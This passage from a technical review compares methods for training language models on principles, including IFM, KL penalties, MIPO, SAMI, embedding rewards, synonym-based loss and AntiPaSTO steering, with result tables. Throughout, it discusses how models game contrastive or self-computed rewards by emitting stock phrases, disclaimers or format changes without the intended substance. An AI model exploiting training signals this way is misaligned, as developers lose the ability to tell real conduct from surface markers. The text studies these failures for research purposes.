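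On the artificial images with known colours, shapes and textures, IFM improved how well the encoder represented all three features at each of the three temperatures tested. The gains on ordinary tasks were smaller. Accuracy on ImageNet100, a set of photographs in 100 categories, rose from 80.4% to 81.1% with the best setting. On lung scans, the encoder explained 61.5% of the variation in one measure of lung function, up from 56.6%, but some improvements on other outcomes weren't statistically significant. IFM also has limits when a shortcut is very strong. It didn't restore image-caption models to their original performance in Bleeker and colleagues' experiments with planted numbers.

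Based on its formula, IFM would subtract a fixed amount from the gap between the matched and mismatched scores in principle training with one mismatched response. In an earlier example, a stock phrase widened this gap from 1 nat to 6 and reduced the push from 0.27 to 0.0025. Subtracting 5 nats would restore the push to 0.27, and averaging the IFM loss with the ordinary loss would give a push of about 0.14. The substance would then receive about 55 times as much training as it would without IFM.

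However, the phrase would receive the same increase. IFM can keep the loss from fading before the model has learned the substance, but in this form it doesn't distinguish the substance from the phrase. Fading also gives the model less opportunity to drift into gibberish, and IFM removes some of that protection. Robinson and colleagues tested IFM on image encoders, where they could see which features improved. A developer using it with SAMI would need a separate measure of conduct.

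### Limiting how far the model moves

Training for only a few steps limits the damage an objective can do, but the safe number of steps varies by model. When Shah and colleagues trained models on the information reward alone, the last usable checkpoint came after 200 steps for Llama and 800 for Qwen, out of a planned 2,000. The developer has to monitor the responses and can't rely on a number of steps that worked for another model.

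A KL penalty more directly limits how far training moves the model. It subtracts from the reward a multiple of the KL divergence, which measures how much the trained model's distribution of responses differs from the starting model's. Shah and colleagues tested the penalty without rewarding correct answers. The table gives the percentage of word problems solved in one attempt and in at least one of five attempts.

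| Model and attempts | Starting model | Information reward | Information reward with KL penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B, one | 53.4 | 61.6 | 55.0 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, five | 86.0 | 91.2 | 90.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, one | 77.0 | 75.2 | 77.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, five | 90.4 | 91.2 | 92.8 |
| R1-distilled Qwen 1.5B, one | 31.2 | 21.8 | 30.2 |
| R1-distilled Qwen 1.5B, five | 70.4 | 62.0 | 71.2 |

With the penalty, single-attempt accuracy stayed within 2 points of the starting model's. The smallest model no longer collapsed, but most of Qwen's improvement also disappeared. The penalty may not be the only cause, because the runs that used it also had learning rates 20 to 33 times lower.

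A KL penalty can also favour the wrong feature, because it favours whichever one requires the smaller change from the starting model. If the starting model shows a feature in a fraction $p$ of its responses, a trained model that always shows it must have a KL divergence of at least $-\ln p$ from the starting model. Suppose that, when told to be honest about uncertainty, the starting model adds a disclaimer to half its answers but gives a calibrated estimate in only one of fifty. Making the disclaimer universal requires a divergence of at least $\ln 2 \approx 0.69$ nats per response, and making the estimate universal requires at least $\ln 50 \approx 3.9$, so the penalty favours the disclaimer. It would favour the estimate if the starting model already gave estimates more often than disclaimers, so its effect depends on how the starting model responds to the principle.

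### Taking the reward from a frozen model

MIPO's target comes from the frozen starting model, which Nam and colleagues expected to make it harder to game. To test this, they compared MIPO with a version of reinforcement learning whose reward comes from the model in training:

$$r(y) = \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x, c) - \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)$$

This reward is high when the user context $c$ makes the response $y$ more probable. The model could raise it without writing a better response, for example by making the same response less probable when the context is missing. The table shows win rates averaged over the three personalisation datasets.

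| Model | Prompting only | Reward from the model in training | SAMI | MIPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 76.6% | 78.6% | 89.1% | 89.3% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 79.4% | 78.6% | 89.8% | 89.5% |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 47.3% | 36.3% | 66.1% | 71.2% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 62.9% | 63.3% | 70.6% | 71.7% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 69.0% | 68.6% | 71.0% | 71.4% |

MIPO beat the reinforcement learning version for every model, and for Qwen2.5 1.5B that version did much worse than prompting. One of the underlying results is identical for the two 3B models, including its standard deviation. This may be a copying error, but it isn't large enough to change the overall pattern.

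The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of freezing the reward, because the training method changed too. SAMI also measures its objective on the model in training, yet it came close to MIPO for most models. The gap more likely arises because reinforcement learning lets the model keep writing new responses and repeat whatever earns a high reward. MIPO uses responses written before training, and in SAMI the model writes a new set only between iterations. If that explains the gap, using saved responses may matter more than freezing the reward.

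A reward from the model being trained sometimes improves results. For Qwen2.5 7B, adding it to an AI judge's score gave an average win rate of 76.3%, compared with 73.4% for the judge's score alone and 71.4% for MIPO. For Llama 3.2 3B, adding it lowered the average from 86.9% to 82.9%.

All these win rates come from AI judges that had the user's context, so they can't show which method relied least on markers.

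### Scoring meaning instead of exact words

Because UpSkill's token-based reward mostly changed format or phrasing, Shah and colleagues also tried a reward based on meaning. A fixed encoder turned each response into a list of numbers, called an embedding. The reward was an estimate of how much these embeddings revealed about the strategy number. Paraphrases should have similar embeddings, so rewording a solution should earn less than changing the method.

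The results were statistically insignificant or negative. The embedding reward occasionally helped the smallest model when combined with the token reward. On Qwen 2.5 7B, it often made some strategies produce incoherent or repetitive text. Shah and colleagues attribute this to the estimator, which had only 30 responses per problem (six for each of five strategies) and is unreliable with few points in many dimensions. It also gave the whole set a single score, so it didn't identify which responses had made the strategies easier to tell apart.

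A better estimator might make training stable without solving the shortcut problem. Experiments on sentence encoders and retrievers suggest that embeddings can also reflect length and topic, so even a small but consistent difference in length could earn the full reward. Unlike the changes that helped simulated robots travel, the embedding reward didn't require the strategies to be far apart.

Zhang, Jurafsky and Shani (2026), in *Learning Concepts, Not Tokens*, changed ordinary next-token training so that a model also gets credit for synonyms. In "this sticker can be placed here", the words "put", "attached" and "positioned" would also fit. Ordinary training rewards only "placed", while their loss adds up the probabilities of all the words in the synonym set $T^*$, given the preceding text $S$:

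$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{concept}} = -\log \sum_{t \in T^*} p(t \mid S)$$

If the model gives "placed" a probability of 0.2 and its synonyms 0.3 in total, the ordinary loss is 1.61 and the synonym loss is 0.69. Finding the synonyms requires no human labels. The language model proposes 100 possible next words for each noun, verb or adjective in the text, and either their embeddings or an instruction-tuned version of the model determines which to keep.

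Zhang and colleagues trained nine base models with 1 to 8 billion parameters on 8,000 short texts, setting aside another 2,000 for validation and testing. The resulting embeddings matched human judgements of sentence similarity better than those from ordinary training on the same texts. Replacing the synonyms with random words didn't work as well, so the benefit came from the synonyms' meaning. The models also did better on factual and scientific questions, but not on common-sense ones. They were slightly worse at predicting text overall, with perplexity (a measure of prediction error) about 1 to 2 points higher than after ordinary training.

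This was not training on principles, and it probably wouldn't remove markers by itself. A model trained to treat "insightful" and "illuminating" as alternatives could still use either word in place of an insight. The synonym sets could also hide differences in substance. If a set grouped "likely" with "certain", the model would get the same credit for a cautious claim as for an overconfident one. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their method could stretch concepts too far. They also found that contrastive fine-tuning for embeddings largely overrode the effect of the earlier synonym training. SAMI's much shorter training might weaken that effect less, but no one has tested the combination.

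### Contrasting internal states

A model can't earn a reward for a stock phrase if the training signal comes before it writes anything. *AntiPaSTO* (Clark, 2026) works this way by training on the model's activations. It uses 800 pairs of unfinished prompts, identical except that one prompt in each pair describes the model as honest and the other as dishonest. The method records the activations at the last token of each prompt. The activations for the two prompts are about 95% the same, and Clark reasons that the difference should reflect how the model would continue under each description.

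The method then trains a small addition to the model's weights with a setting that can be +1 or −1. The loss rewards the two settings for moving the activations in opposite directions along the difference between the prompts. Two constraints still depend on the model's output probabilities. One limits how much the next-token probabilities can change, with a tighter limit where the model was confident. The other requires the two settings to shift the model's preferences in opposite directions. The loss doesn't determine which setting means "honest", so Clark identifies it after training with a small validation set.

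Clark tested AntiPaSTO on yes-or-no answers to 1,360 moral dilemmas from a separate benchmark. The main score rises with changes in the intended direction and falls with changes in the wrong direction or on unrelated questions. Gemma 3 1B scored 31.2 with AntiPaSTO, compared with 4.5 when prompted to be honest or dishonest and 13.0 with prompts designed by another language model. The model had learned more than to repeat words from its training prompts, because the AntiPaSTO tests didn't use the descriptions from training and a yes-or-no answer can't include a disclaimer.

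The results on the control questions are less favourable. Clark added 40 questions whose answers honesty shouldn't affect, on subjects such as arithmetic and favourite colours. The table shows how often answers changed between yes and no.

| Model | Method | Honesty questions | Control questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 270M | AntiPaSTO | 42.9% | 19.9% |
| Gemma 3 270M | Prompting | 0.3% | 18.6% |
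| Gemma 3 1B | AntiPaSTO | 29.9% | 47.0% |
| Gemma 3 1B | Prompting | 10.0% | 13.4% |
| Qwen3 4B | AntiPaSTO | 13.2% | 19.2% |
| Qwen3 4B | Prompting | 6.6% | 73.3% |

In every model except the smallest, AntiPaSTO changed a larger share of answers on the control questions than on the honesty questions. Some control answers may change easily because the model has no strong preference between blue and red. But in OLMo 3 7B Think, the average log ratio also shifted more on the control questions. Moving from −1 to +1 shifted it by 0.8 nats on honesty questions, 1.0 on mathematics and 1.6 on arbitrary preferences.

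The prefix words may therefore have become a different kind of shortcut. The difference between "honest" and "dishonest" in a model's activations can include everything the model associates with those words, such as approval, confidence or a tendency to agree. Any of these could change answers to moral dilemmas without making the model more honest. One printed example doesn't show the intended change. When asked whether to tell a white lie to a boss, the model favoured lying by 1.125 nats when steered towards honesty, 1.000 when steered towards dishonesty and 0.625 without steering. Clark describes the change as smooth and monotonic, but in this example steering in either direction made the model favour lying more.

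Training separate versions with other pairs of words, such as "truthful" and "deceptive", would help test this. If the versions changed the same honesty answers but different control answers, the effect they share would be better evidence of honesty. The method takes about an hour per value on one high-end processor for models with up to 4 billion parameters. Results vary considerably with the random starting point. Larger models needed extra tuning, and even with it, Llama 3.1 8B scored 9.4, compared with 19.9 for prompting.

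### Training on reasons

Developers can also teach a model why a principle exists. Anthropic explored this in 2026 in "Teaching Claude why" and in its work on model spec midtraining, which trains a model between pretraining and fine-tuning on documents about how it should behave.

Giving the reason for a short principle can specify conduct that the principle leaves open. For example, if the reason is that users need to know which answers to check, putting the same disclaimer on every answer doesn't satisfy it.

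But a model could also learn to recite the explanation, which would then be a longer marker. The Anthropic work is about how well conduct carries over to situations outside training. It didn't use contrastive objectives or test for surface markers, so it is not direct evidence that reasons prevent the shortcuts SAMI and MIPO allow. A developer who combined the approaches would have to exclude any recited reasons from the text that the contrastive loss scores, as Fränken and colleagues appear to have done with their model's reasoning.
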